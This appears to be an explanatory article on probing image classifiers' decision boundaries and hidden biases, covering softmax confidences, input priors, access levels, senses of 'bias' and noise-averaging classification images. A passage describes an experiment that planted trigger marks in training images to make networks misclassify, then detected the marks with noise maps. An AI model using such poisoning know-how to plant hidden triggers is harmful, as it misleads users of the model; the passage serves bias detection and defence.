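# Methods for probing classifier decision boundaries and hidden biases

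## Classifiers, boundaries, typical inputs and bias

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the labels on many examples. Training also determines the answer for every other possible input, including random noise, blank images and scenes nobody has photographed. Probing methods explore those other inputs. Some recover the inputs that a classifier treats as typical of a class, and others find the decision boundaries, where its answer changes. Researchers use both to look for hidden biases, which are unintended patterns in the answers that an ordinary accuracy test can miss.

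### From an input to a label

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives confidences of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier labels the image "chicken" because that class has the largest confidence. These confidences are only the output of a formula, and checking whether 69% of such images really show chickens requires data.

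A classifier's confidence can change while its label stays the same. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence for chicken from 0.69 to 0.90 on this image, and it doesn't change the label of any image.

With two classes the arithmetic needs only one number, the difference o between the two logits, and the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−o)). An invented example with two features shows the geometry. It borrows a worry from Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*: if every training photograph of a snowmobile also contains snow, a learning algorithm may come to use the snow. Let s be the amount of snow in a picture and v the strength of a vehicle shape, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that training has produced

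o = 4s + 2v − 3.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answer changes. Here it is the straight line 4s + 2v = 3, where o = 0 and the confidence is one half. A picture with s = 0.5 and v = 0.5 lies on it, and so does one with s = 0.25 and v = 1. A level set is the set of inputs that receive the same stated confidence. For a confidence of 0.9, o must be about 2.2, so that level set is the parallel line 4s + 2v = 5.2. In networks with hidden layers, the boundary and level sets can be curved, but the definitions stay the same.

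Inputs on one level set need not look alike. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread. The images to which it assigns exactly 50% probability for each class include natural pictures that could pass for either and artificially perturbed images unlike anything in the ordinary data.

### Three meanings of "typical"

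Asking what the classifier treats as a typical snowmobile is ambiguous, and the different probing methods answer different versions of the question.

One version is to find the input with the highest score. In the example, this is the picture with s = 1 and v = 1, which shows a clear vehicle in full snow and has a confidence of 0.95. Without the upper limits on s and v, there would be no highest score, because o could grow forever. The highest-scoring input is an extreme and can be a poor guide to the rest of the class. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) compared the nine training photographs that score highest for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, with random photographs from the same class, and the random ones were more diverse.

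Another version uses the average of the inputs that the classifier accepts into the class. For example, suppose a classifier is given four pictures: a vehicle on snow, bare snow, a vehicle without snow, and a picture with neither. If it accepts the two with snow, their average has full snow and half a vehicle, which matches none of the four. The average can also fall outside the class. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) averaged the random noise images that a digit classifier had labelled 8, and the classifier labelled the average 2.

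The remaining version requires a draw from p(x|c), the probability distribution over inputs x given the class c. Many draws together show the spread of a class and any separate clusters in it, which an average blurs together. *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (Peterson, Suchow and colleagues, 2018) makes this contrast for human categories, where averaging recovers a single mean picture and sampling recovers the whole distribution. The means are enough to place the boundary between categories if each category is one round cloud of the same width, but a classifier's classes need not have that shape.

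### Why the input prior matters

A classifier supplies p(c|x), its confidence in a class given an input. To get p(x|c) from it, write the joint probability of an input and a class in two ways:

p(x, c) = p(c|x) p(x) = p(x|c) p(c).

Dividing by p(c) gives p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c). For a chosen class p(c) is the same for every x, so

p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) p(x).

The factor p(x) is the input prior, the distribution of inputs that a method searches or samples from. The person running the probe, not the classifier, determines this prior, knowingly or not, by taking inputs from white noise, a photo archive or a generator (a model that produces realistic inputs).

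The four pictures show how much that choice matters. Each cell in the table gives a picture's share of the prior, then its share of the draws from the class "snowmobile".

| Picture | Confidence in "snowmobile" | Even mix | Ski-resort photographs | Showroom photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on snow | 0.95 | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| Bare snow | 0.73 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
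| Vehicle, no snow | 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.09 |

With ski-resort photographs, the typical "snowmobile" is an empty snowfield, and an auditor would suspect a gross error. The same classifier looks sound with showroom photographs, where the typical "snowmobile" is an indoor vehicle, even though it gives that picture a confidence of only 0.27 and labels it "not a snowmobile". This happens because the probability of drawing an input from p(x|c) is proportional to the classifier's confidence multiplied by the input's frequency, so a high frequency can make up for a low confidence.

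A picture's gain is its share among the draws divided by its share in the prior. It changes with the prior, so bare snow has a gain of about 1.5 in the even mix and nearly 4 among the showroom photographs. But the ratio between two pictures' gains stays the same. Bare snow's gain is about 2.7 times the indoor vehicle's under all three priors, because 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7. A recovered picture is therefore evidence about the classifier only when compared with the prior that produced it.

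Leaving out a realistic prior doesn't avoid the problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a search guided by p(c|x) alone tends to end in unrecognizable images with high confidence. Booth and colleagues use the dependence on the prior by removing a class from what a generator can generate, so any image the classifier then assigns to that class with high confidence must be a mistake.

### Levels of access

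The access a classifier's owner allows also affects what a probe can recover. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and observing outputs), grey-box access (limited internal information, such as probabilities) and white-box access (full access, including gradients and weights). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same division and counts logits as grey-box. For classifiers, a finer division into hard labels, scores, gradients and weights is more useful.

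With hard-label access to the snowmobile classifier, a prober sees only the winning class. As the prober slowly raises s, the label flips at s = 0.75 with no vehicle in the picture and at s = 0.25 with a full vehicle. Those two points determine the boundary line but not the confidences, because 8s + 4v − 6 has the same boundary.

With scores, three queries are enough. The confidences for the pictures (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) convert back into o = −3, 1 and −1, which give the coefficients 4, 2 and −3. A gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input number, gives the 4 and the 2 in a single query. This saves few queries with two features but very many with an image of 150,000 numbers, where measuring slopes from scores alone takes about one query per number. Someone with the weights can read off 4, 2 and −3 without any queries.

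In a network with hidden layers, the slopes differ from input to input, so even someone with full access must still work out what the weights do together. Access can also be partial. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the owner's system but cannot copy the weights.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The −3 in the example is a bias in the oldest technical sense. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* defines the bias term as the offset that sets the prediction when all features are zero. Networks contain many such terms, and they are harmless parts of the arithmetic. Borji and Lin, who call their averaged noise patterns "bias maps", add a footnote asking readers not to confuse the two. (Hellström and colleagues list many further senses, among them inductive bias, a learning algorithm's preference for some functions over others, without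 which it could not generalize at all.)

A second meaning of bias is a default answer, the class a model chooses when the input contains no evidence. In the example, the bias term sets this default, giving a picture with neither feature a confidence of 0.05. In a deep network, no single number sets the default, and it can be strange. Borji and Lin's digit classifier, for instance, labelled most white noise as 8.

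A classifier's defaults are hard to measure because an input with evidence removed is still an input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its answers had been spread roughly evenly over the classes, but after the change they were concentrated on a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A pattern of black squares looks something like a crossword, so the classifier was probably responding to the squares and not to a lack of evidence. A vision transformer, a network that handles an image as separate patches, lets experimenters drop patches entirely, and its answers stayed evenly spread when they did.

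Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same sensitivity. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the images for 1,000 questions with pure black and tested nine models. Two models from the Qwen3-VL family refused to answer, or said that the image was blank, in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. The Qwen3 models appear to have almost no defaults on this test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models no image and an explicit "unknown" option, and all five models tested, including three from the Qwen3 family, chose that option at a rate that rounds to zero. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different questions and answer formats, and one used black images while the other used none. But a default found in one format can't be assumed in another.

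Reliance on a spurious signal is a third kind of bias. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define such a signal as a feature that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process behind the task. Their example is a hospital's tag in the corner of a hand X-ray, which has no clinical connection to the patient's age. They measure reliance by adding the signal to inputs that lack it and calculating the rate at which predictions flip to the associated class. They call a model spurious if this rate is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes an older case, in which a classifier had learned to associate aeroplanes with featureless image borders. Padding the borders with random noise lowered its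 aeroplane score more than padding them with a plain colour.

Definitions of a spurious feature differ. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core features carry during training, but adds none in deployment. A hospital tag that continues to predict age wherever the model is used is not spurious under that definition. It is still spurious under the definition of Adebayo and colleagues, who accept that a domain expert therefore has to make the judgement.

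The remaining meaning of bias, the one used in news reports, is social bias. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair, and ties it to protected attributes such as gender, race and age. Social bias can overlap with spurious signals, since a model may use gender as a shortcut to the label, but it can also arise without them. Hellström and colleagues describe an automated passport system in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it registered his eyes as closed, and they suggest that the training data may have included too few pictures of Asian men. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs may not remove the bias, because other features, such as an area code, can act as proxies for race.

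### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training but drawn from the same source. If snow accompanies every snowmobile in the source, it does so in the test set too. A better classifier than the one above would ignore snow, with o = 6v − 3. Both classifiers give o = 3 for a vehicle in snow and o = −3 for a picture with neither. They therefore give the same labels and confidences on any test set made up of those two kinds of picture, however large it is. Their outputs differ only on pictures of snow without a snowmobile or a snowmobile without snow, such as one indoors.

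Classifiers with strong accuracy can still rely on spurious features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) examined two classifiers with strong accuracy on a task involving glasses and found that they relied on different features, with quite distinct spurious patterns. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes the standard laboratory example, a model that recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them and is "right for the wrong reasons" until a waterbird appears on land. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* also notes that a low-accuracy classifier's errors often come from confusing similar classes, in which case attributing them to a shortcut means little.

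Average accuracy can hide unequal treatment of groups. If 95% of a test set comes from one group, a classifier that is right on 98% of that group and only 60% of the other still has an overall accuracy of 96%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern of high average accuracy and unacceptably low accuracy for certain subgroups in its survey of work on spurious correlations. Reporting results by group exposes the gap, but only for groups that someone thought to label.

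Test sets also contain few examples near the decision boundary. Booth and colleagues looked for images that a digit classifier rated as equally likely to be either of two digits. Of the 45 possible pairs of digits, they found such images for 10 in the test set and for 38 with their own search. Test sets reveal even less about default answers. The classifier that labelled most white noise as 8 was right on 99.2% of its test images, but those images were all digits, so its accuracy didn't show how it would label noise.

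## Averaging random noise by the label it receives

A classifier given an image of random noise must still assign it a class, even though the image contains no digits or faces. By chance, some noise images have slightly more of the features the classifier uses to identify a class, and this affects their labels. A prober can average the noise images that received one label and subtract the average of those that received another. This cancels most of the randomness and leaves the features that influenced the labels. The result, called a classification image, can be computed with only hard-label access.

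The method comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Albert Ahumada and colleagues devised it around 1971 to study hearing. Most later researchers have used it to study vision, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*. Ahumada's first visual experiment, in 1996, examined how people judge whether two line segments are aligned. Psychologists also call the method reverse correlation, because it works backwards from the answers to the parts of the stimulus associated with them.

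### The four-average formula

In the standard experiment there are two signals, such as a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7. On each trial the experimenter picks one, adds a fresh noise image, and records which of the two the observer (a person or a classifier) reports. Afterwards the experimenter throws the signals away, keeps the noise images, and sorts them into four piles by signal and answer. If n̄₁₂ is the average noise on trials where the signal was 1 and the answer was 2, and so on, the classification image is

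c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁).

Extra brightness goes with answer 2 at pixels where c is large and positive, and with answer 1 where c is large and negative. Pixels where c is near zero had no measurable influence. Each pile counts equally, so a few errors weigh as much as many correct answers. This is useful because an error shows that the noise was strong enough to outweigh the signal.

If the noise averages to zero and the observer has no overall preference for either answer, the formula reduces to the average noise for answer 2 minus the average noise for answer 1, whatever the signal was. A prober can then leave out the signal. Borji and Lin used about 10 million trials to test mixtures of digit and noise on a small network that separates 1s from 7s. The template faded as they reduced the digit's share, but with no digit it still resembled the template from images that were 30% digit.

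### Why a linear classifier's template comes out

The snowmobile classifier with o = 4s + 2v − 3 shows the effect in two dimensions. A prober starts with a picture on the decision boundary, where s = 0.5 and v = 0.5, and repeatedly adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature. The average noise that produces the answer "snowmobile" minus the average noise that produces the other answer is about 0.14 for snow and 0.07 for vehicle shape. This two-to-one ratio matches that of the weights 4 and 2, so the prober learns that snow counts twice as much as vehicle shape.

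The same argument works for an image with d pixels. Suppose a classifier has a template w, a list of d weights, and labels a noise image n as A when w·n is positive and as B otherwise. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every pixel and no correlation between pixels.

We can write each noise image as n = a·w/‖w‖ + r, where a measures how far the noise extends in the template's direction and r is perpendicular to the template. The label depends only on the sign of a.

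Second, Gaussian noise of this kind has the same distribution in every direction, so r is independent of a. Sorting by label therefore doesn't change the distribution of r, and r averages zero in both groups.

Third, a is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average of its positive values is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the average of its negative values is the same number with a minus sign. Subtracting one pile's average from the other gives

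average noise for A − average noise for B = 2σ√(2/π) · w/‖w‖.

This has the template's direction, but its length depends only on the noise. The template's own length is lost, as it always is with hard-label access, and so is any offset. If the classifier has an offset and the labels are unbalanced, only the multiplier changes, not the direction.

The second step fails when neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together. The difference of averages then points along Σw, where Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, and a pixel can appear influential only because its neighbour is. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the standard correction of multiplying every noise image by the inverse of Σ before taking the four averages.

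With two classes and uncorrelated Gaussian noise, the classification image is proportional to the average of the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary, with each part of the boundary weighted by how densely the noise covers it. At each point, the perpendicular direction is the shortest way across. These directions are all w when the boundary is flat, but they vary along a curved boundary, so their average may describe none of them well. The average also describes the boundary only where the noise falls, which for pure white noise is far from any photograph.

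### How many noise images it takes

Suppose the labels split evenly over N noise images. Each average then covers N/2 images, and chance leaves an error in their difference of about 2σ/√N per pixel. The template's direction has length one spread over d pixels, so a typical entry is 1/√d and a typical pixel of the true difference is 2σ√(2/π)/√d. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the signal-to-noise ratio per pixel:

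√(2N/πd).

The strength of the noise cancels out of the ratio. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits for testing classifiers, have 28 × 28 pixels, so d is 784. With 10,000 noise images the ratio is about 2.85, which is enough to make out a rough template by eye. With a million it is about 28.5. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and reaching a ratio of 2.85 takes about 1.9 million noise images.

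Unbalanced labels increase the number of images needed. If one class receives only 1% of the noise, the ratio falls to about a third of its balanced value, and the prober needs roughly nine times as many images to make up for it. People are harder to probe than classifiers because they tire and don't always give the same answer to the same image. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports that early experiments with pure noise took thousands of trials per participant.

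### Digits and small photographs

Borji and Lin's 2019 experiments are the fullest test of the method on artificial networks, though the networks they studied most closely were small even for that time. Their main subject was the digit classifier described earlier, which labels most white noise as 8. It is a convolutional network, or CNN, which slides small filters across an image and combines the results. They gave it a million white-noise images and averaged the images that received each label.

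People could easily recognize the digits 0 to 7 in the maps. When the experimenters fed the ten maps back to the network, it labelled all of them correctly except the map for 8. The maps began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images, roughly the number the calculation above predicts for a visible template. The match may be partly luck, since the network isn't linear and it assigned some labels much more often than others. Weighting each noise image by the network's confidence, or keeping only those with high confidence, made no significant difference to the maps, so scores would have added little to hard labels here.

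Three other kinds of classifier gave maps that did not look like digits: logistic regression, a network without convolutions, and a recurrent network, which reads the image in sequence. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with one template per class, classified 92.46% of test images correctly. The other two did not label any noise images as 1.

To measure how much information the maps held, Borji and Lin used them as a crude classifier. They multiplied a test image by each map, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the class with the largest total. The table compares the results with those for other templates. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and chance accuracy is 10% in both columns.

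| Templates | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN's maps from white noise | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| CNN's maps from structured noise | 35.5% | 21.67% |
| Logistic regression's maps from white noise | 47.6% | – |
| Mean training images | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% | – |

The CNN's maps looked more like digits than logistic regression's did, but they classified digits much worse. The derivation suggests why. Logistic regression compares an image with linear templates, so noise averaging estimates something the model uses. Those templates need not look like digits, because they pick out the places where one digit differs from the others. The CNN has no single template per class, and its maps average over many pieces of a curved boundary. Borji and Lin took the digit-like maps as a hint that CNNs extract features the way human vision does.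 The accuracies give this little support, since a map can look like a digit and still leave out most of what the network does.

Logistic regression's maps also fell 36 points short of the weights they were meant to estimate. Part of the gap probably comes from having ten classes. Noise is labelled 3 when template 3 scores higher than the other nine, so the average of that noise mixes all ten templates. Another part may be estimation error in the classes that received few noise samples. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* warns that such error usually lowers performance when an experimenter reuses a map as a template, and its remedies include filtering and smoothing the map first.

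On CIFAR-10, the CNN's maps did not resemble the classes at all. Borji and Lin suggest that alignment is one reason, because a digit is centered in its image while a frog can be anywhere. Even the mean training images, computed with the true labels, scored only 28.69%, so any method that gives each class one fixed template is unlikely to score much higher.

They also tested whether the maps could change the network's answers. They blended a map into an input at a fixed share and counted how often the network gave the map's class. When the map made up half the mixture, the network gave that class for 20.7% of white noise inputs, about twice the chance rate of 10%, but for only 10.2% of real digits, which is no effect. At four fifths, the rates were 66.6% for noise and 21.4% for real digits, whereas the mean training image of the target class succeeded on 99.4% of real digits. The maps describe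 the boundary fairly well among noise images and poorly among digits, as expected, since they were measured on noise.

In their experiment closest to bias-hunting, Borji and Lin planted marks in the training images. They put a small x in the top-left corner of half the 0s in the MNIST training set and relabelled those images as 1. In a second training set, they put a c-shaped mark in the top-right corner of half the 8s and relabelled those as 9. Networks trained on these sets were nearly perfect on clean test images but misclassified every 0 or 8 that carried the mark. The averaged noise maps looked much like those of the untouched network, except for a strong new spot where the mark had been placed. A bird-to-cat version on CIFAR-10, with an H-shaped mark, also left a visible trace. For comparison, they averaged the gradient of the network's error over the digit training images, which showed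 the mark only faintly.

This is a favourable case for the method. The mark was always in the same place and overrode everything else in the image, so it behaved like a strong linear template. A mark that moved around would have been smeared across the map. The experimenters also knew where to look, and they did not measure how often someone who didn't know would see a suspicious spot in an untouched network's map.

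### Noise with structure

White noise is inefficient because it rarely resembles anything a classifier was built to recognize. Experimenters can use fewer samples if the noise varies in fewer, more relevant ways, which amounts to choosing a narrower input prior.

Borji and Lin built such noise from Gabor wavelets, small striped patches that each have a position, a stripe width and a tilt. They described all 60,000 MNIST training images as mixtures of 960 wavelets. Then they found the 250 patterns of variation that account for 96.1% of the differences between those mixtures, and combined random amounts of each to make noise images that varied in 250 ways instead of 784. The resulting maps looked more like their classes, and their accuracy on MNIST rose by nearly ten points. On CIFAR-10 the maps also looked better, but their accuracy fell by two points.

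They also used two weak generators, trained on digits just long enough to produce faint digit-like shapes, and got a recognizable map from about 100 images. Much of that gain comes from the generators' prior toward digit shapes. If a generator produces blurry 3s and the classifier labels them correctly, the average will look like a 3 whatever features the classifier used. A clear map from a few structured-noise images can therefore be weaker evidence about the classifier than a murky map that took many white-noise images.

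Structured noise doesn't spread evenly over the classes either. Borji and Lin gave a million Gabor noise images to a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures with ten classes. The classifier put 484,047 of them in class 8 (bags) and three in class 5 (sandals). The counts indicate its default answers, but the average map for sandals is still mostly noise because it comes from only three images.

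Because of this problem, the method barely worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin gave a million structured noise images to seven pretrained networks and used the resulting maps to classify 50,000 photographs. ResNet152 did best, with an accuracy of 0.18% against a chance level of 0.1%, or about 90 photographs right instead of 50. It never chose 564 of the 1,000 classes for any noise image. Two other networks put all the noise images in a single class, and two scored below chance. The noise images were 32 × 32 pixels, which kept each run to about two minutes but probably hurt the results, because the networks had been trained on 224 × 224 images. Even at full size, a million images would probably be too few, according to the formula for the number of samples needed.

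Psychologists also add the noise to a blurred base image, such as a neutral face. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, this cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. The base image brings every trial close to the boundary of interest, so a small amount of noise can change the answer. But the map then describes the boundary only around that base image.

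Another way is to match the noise to the base image's spatial frequencies, meaning its mix of coarse and fine detail. *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) compared such noise with white noise in a task where people judged which way two rectangles were tilted. The tailored noise gave readable maps from fewer than 1,000 trials, while white noise did not produce them even with all 3,750.

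A third way, described in *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), is to draw white noise in a space of image features, such as edges and colours, and turn it back into pictures to show online workers. The classification image is the average, in feature space, of the noise that workers took for an object, minus the average of the rest. The method uses no photographs, which may protect the templates from the peculiarities of any one photo collection.

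Experimenters can also add noise to properties that people have names for. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) added noise to either the three-dimensional shape or the surface texture of a computer-generated face and asked a ResNet to identify the person. Across 10,000 such variations of two faces, shape noise left accuracy at 100%, while texture noise lowered it by about 55%. People show the opposite pattern, seeing a slightly different person when the shape changes but not when the texture does. The experiment measured accuracy and did not average the noise, but it compared only two properties, and its result is much easier to describe than a map of pixels.

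### Averages for single neurons

Neuroscientists use the same idea on single cells. They show an animal random images, record when a neuron fires, and average the images that came just before each spike. This spike-triggered average is

μ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ the number of spikes that followed it, and n the total number of spikes. In an artificial network, the neuron's activation takes the place of the spike count. The average gives an unbiased estimate of the neuron's template only if the noise has the same distribution in every direction, the property on which the derivation for classifiers also relied.

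Borji and Lin gave a million random patterns to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed these averages for several layers. In the first layer, the averages were the same as the filters the networks had learned. This follows from the derivation, because a first-layer neuron applies a linear template and then a simple squashing function. For the CIFAR-10 network, they had to replace the usual activation function with a smoother one because some neurons otherwise never responded to noise.

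A spike-triggered average can miss a template entirely. Imagine a neuron that responds to a vertical bar whether the bar is bright on dark or dark on bright, with y = a², where a measures how strongly the bar is present. Bright-bar and dark-bar images earn equal responses and cancel, so the average is a blank image. Spike-triggered covariance recovers the bar by looking at spread instead of the mean:

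Λ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

This matrix gives the variance of the images in every direction, with each image weighted by the response. In the example, the variance is 3σ² along the bar and σ² in every direction perpendicular to it, so the bar is the only eigenvector of Λ whose variance differs from that of the original noise. With several such features, the method recovers the space they span, but not necessarily each feature separately.

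The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has about 308,000 distinct entries to estimate for an MNIST image and about 11 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. Borji and Lin gave the formula but left applying it to networks for later work.

### Classes with several templates

Many classes have more than one typical form. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, and a classifier may match both. Averaging noise by label alone then blends the two forms, and the resulting map looks just like that of a classifier with a single blended template.

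Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, found a way to tell these cases apart. In their experiment a light square appeared at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right of a noisy display, and people reported only whether it was at the top or the bottom. The best possible strategy keeps two templates for each answer. It compares the display S with every template T and computes

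L(top)/L(bottom) = Σ exp(−‖S − T‖²/2σ²) over the top templates ÷ Σ exp(−‖S − T‖²/2σ²) over the bottom templates,

then answers "top" if the ratio is above 1. A simpler observer has one blended template per answer, such as "both top squares light".

They solved this by sorting the noise by the exact signal as well as by the answer, which gives eight piles. For the blended observer, the map is the same whether the square was on the left or the right. The observer with separate templates gives more weight to the place where the square was. If the square was at the top left and this observer answered "bottom", the noise must have darkened the top-left corner, because the top-left template was close to matching. Noise in the top-right corner mattered less, since the top-right template was already a poor match.

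Gold and colleagues checked this with 16,000 simulated trials and then tested four people with 4,000 trials each. They calculated the ratio of the weight on the square's true location to the weight on its neighbour. The ratio was exactly 1 for the simulated blended observer, about 2.5 for the simulated observer with separate templates, and about 2.5 for the people. The two models made strongly opposite predictions on only 135 of the human trials, and people answered as the separate-template model predicted on 113 of them.

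The results were less clear in a second task, sorting striped patterns by stripe width. People's maps again depended on the tilt of the pattern they had seen, so a single template per class could not be right. But the model with separate templates predicted individual answers only slightly better than the blended model, and it used a wider range of widths and tilts than people did. So the method can rule out a single template without showing that any particular alternative is correct.

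A prober could do the same with a digit classifier by adding noise to 7s with and without a crossbar, then comparing the maps. The prober must already suspect that the two forms matter, which limits the method's use in a search for unknown biases.

A similar difficulty arises when an observer looks for a target anywhere in the image, because the noise that resembles the target turns up in a different place on each trial and averaging blurs it. A convolutional network also detects its features in many places. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes a method by the psychologists Bosco Tjan and Anirvan Nandy, who analysed the noise that masked a target when the observer answered wrongly. The experimenter knows where the target was on those trials, so the noise that hid it lines up across trials.

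An experimenter can also test whether the linear description is good enough. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler proved in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency* that if an observer is a linear template plus internal noise, its classification image determines its efficiency, which is its performance relative to the best possible observer. The experimenter can therefore predict the efficiency from the map and compare it with the measured one. A mismatch shows that the observer does something the map leaves out. For a network, a simpler check is to compare the map's labels with the network's own labels on new inputs. The accuracies in the table above instead compare the maps with the true labels.

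### Faces, speech and vision-language models

Later work on faces compared networks directly with people. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) started with a face midway between the average male and average female faces. They made 20,000 noisy versions of it, each overlaid with a random pattern of waves at five scales, from coarse to fine. They mainly tested VGG-Face, a network trained to recognize individuals, after retraining it to classify faces as male or female with 98.6% accuracy. Sixteen people did the same task with 1,000 noisy faces each.

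The network's map had a correlation of 0.73 with the human map. The correlation was 0.87 for coarse detail but only 0.11 at the finest scale. Song and colleagues then tested AlexNet, a network trained on general objects, which reached 89.3% on the same task after retraining. Its map had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. A network with VGG-Face's architecture but AlexNet's kind of training also differed from people, so the researchers concluded that experience in telling individuals apart, not the architecture, had produced the human-like map.

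Song and colleagues also reused the maps as classifiers on 26,902 faces and measured the gap between the scores of female and male faces in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for VGG-Face's map, 1.58 for the human map and 0.30 for a randomly shuffled map. AlexNet's map gave −0.35, a gap in the wrong direction. They read this as further evidence that AlexNet relied on different information from people. It also suggests that the map describes AlexNet poorly. AlexNet is right on 89.3% of faces, so it can't be using a template that ranks them backwards. Its decisions on real faces must depend on something that the linear average around one neutral face did not capture. The reuse test supports VGG-Face's map, which makes the comparison between VGG-Face and people more convincing.

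More recent studies of faces and speech test people and use networks as tools. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, asked people to memorize a face, computed their classification images, and used a face-recognition network to measure how closely the images matched the real face. The similarity became stable after about 200 trials, but the network could not always identify which face a group had memorized.

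*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) used the speech recognizer Whisper to find sounds about halfway between two words. The experimenters then made 500 random changes to the pitch and timing of each recording and asked listeners which word they heard. The resulting maps show when in the recording a change of speed made a listener more likely to hear one of the words. Using a network to find sounds near the boundary would work equally well if the listener were another network.

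*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also puts white noise into current vision models, but doesn't average it by label. It tests the DINO family of models, which learn image features without labels. White noise has no spatial pattern, so the features computed from it shouldn't have one either. But in DINOv2 and DINOv3, a few feature directions formed smooth or grid-like patterns across the image, and much of the response was the same for every noise image. The effect was faint in the original DINO.

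The same directions dominate the models' features on photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions accounted for 65% of the variation. When Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down, the models became much better at separating objects from their backgrounds without further training. This is good evidence that a pattern found in noise also matters on real images. The patterns are in the features rather than in any class, but a classifier built on those features could inherit them as part of its default answer.

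For vision-language models, the nearest equivalent uses blank and scrambled images. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used FacesInThings, a set of photographs of ordinary things, such as household objects, that happen to look like faces. They asked models whether each face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They repeated the question with each picture cut into tiles and shuffled, and with a flat patch of the picture's average colour. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, answered "human" for 59% of the face-like pictures, 25% of the shuffled ones and none of the flat patches, so its answer depended at least partly on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for 51% of the face-like pictures, 59% of the shuffled ones and every flat patch. When asked simply to describe 20 flat patches, it described a person in all of them.

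These results would complicate averaging noise for such a model, because a model that gives the same answer to every blank or noisy image leaves the second pile empty, with nothing to subtract. The wording of the question also moves the boundary. Chen and colleagues had described the categories as kinds of face ("a human face", "an animal face"), and when they gave only the category names, Qwen2-VL's rate of "human" answers for flat patches fell from 100% to zero. A classification image for a vision-language model would therefore apply to only one wording of the question, and a prober would need to recompute it for each new wording.

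## Sampling inputs by the model's confidence or choices

Averaging noise gives one map per class, while a sampler returns many separate inputs. The sampler starts from one input, makes random changes, and keeps or rejects each change according to the model's response, so most of the inputs it visits meet a condition set by the prober. The condition can be a given level of confidence, such as an even split between two classes, or a comparison in which the model chooses between the changed input and the old one.

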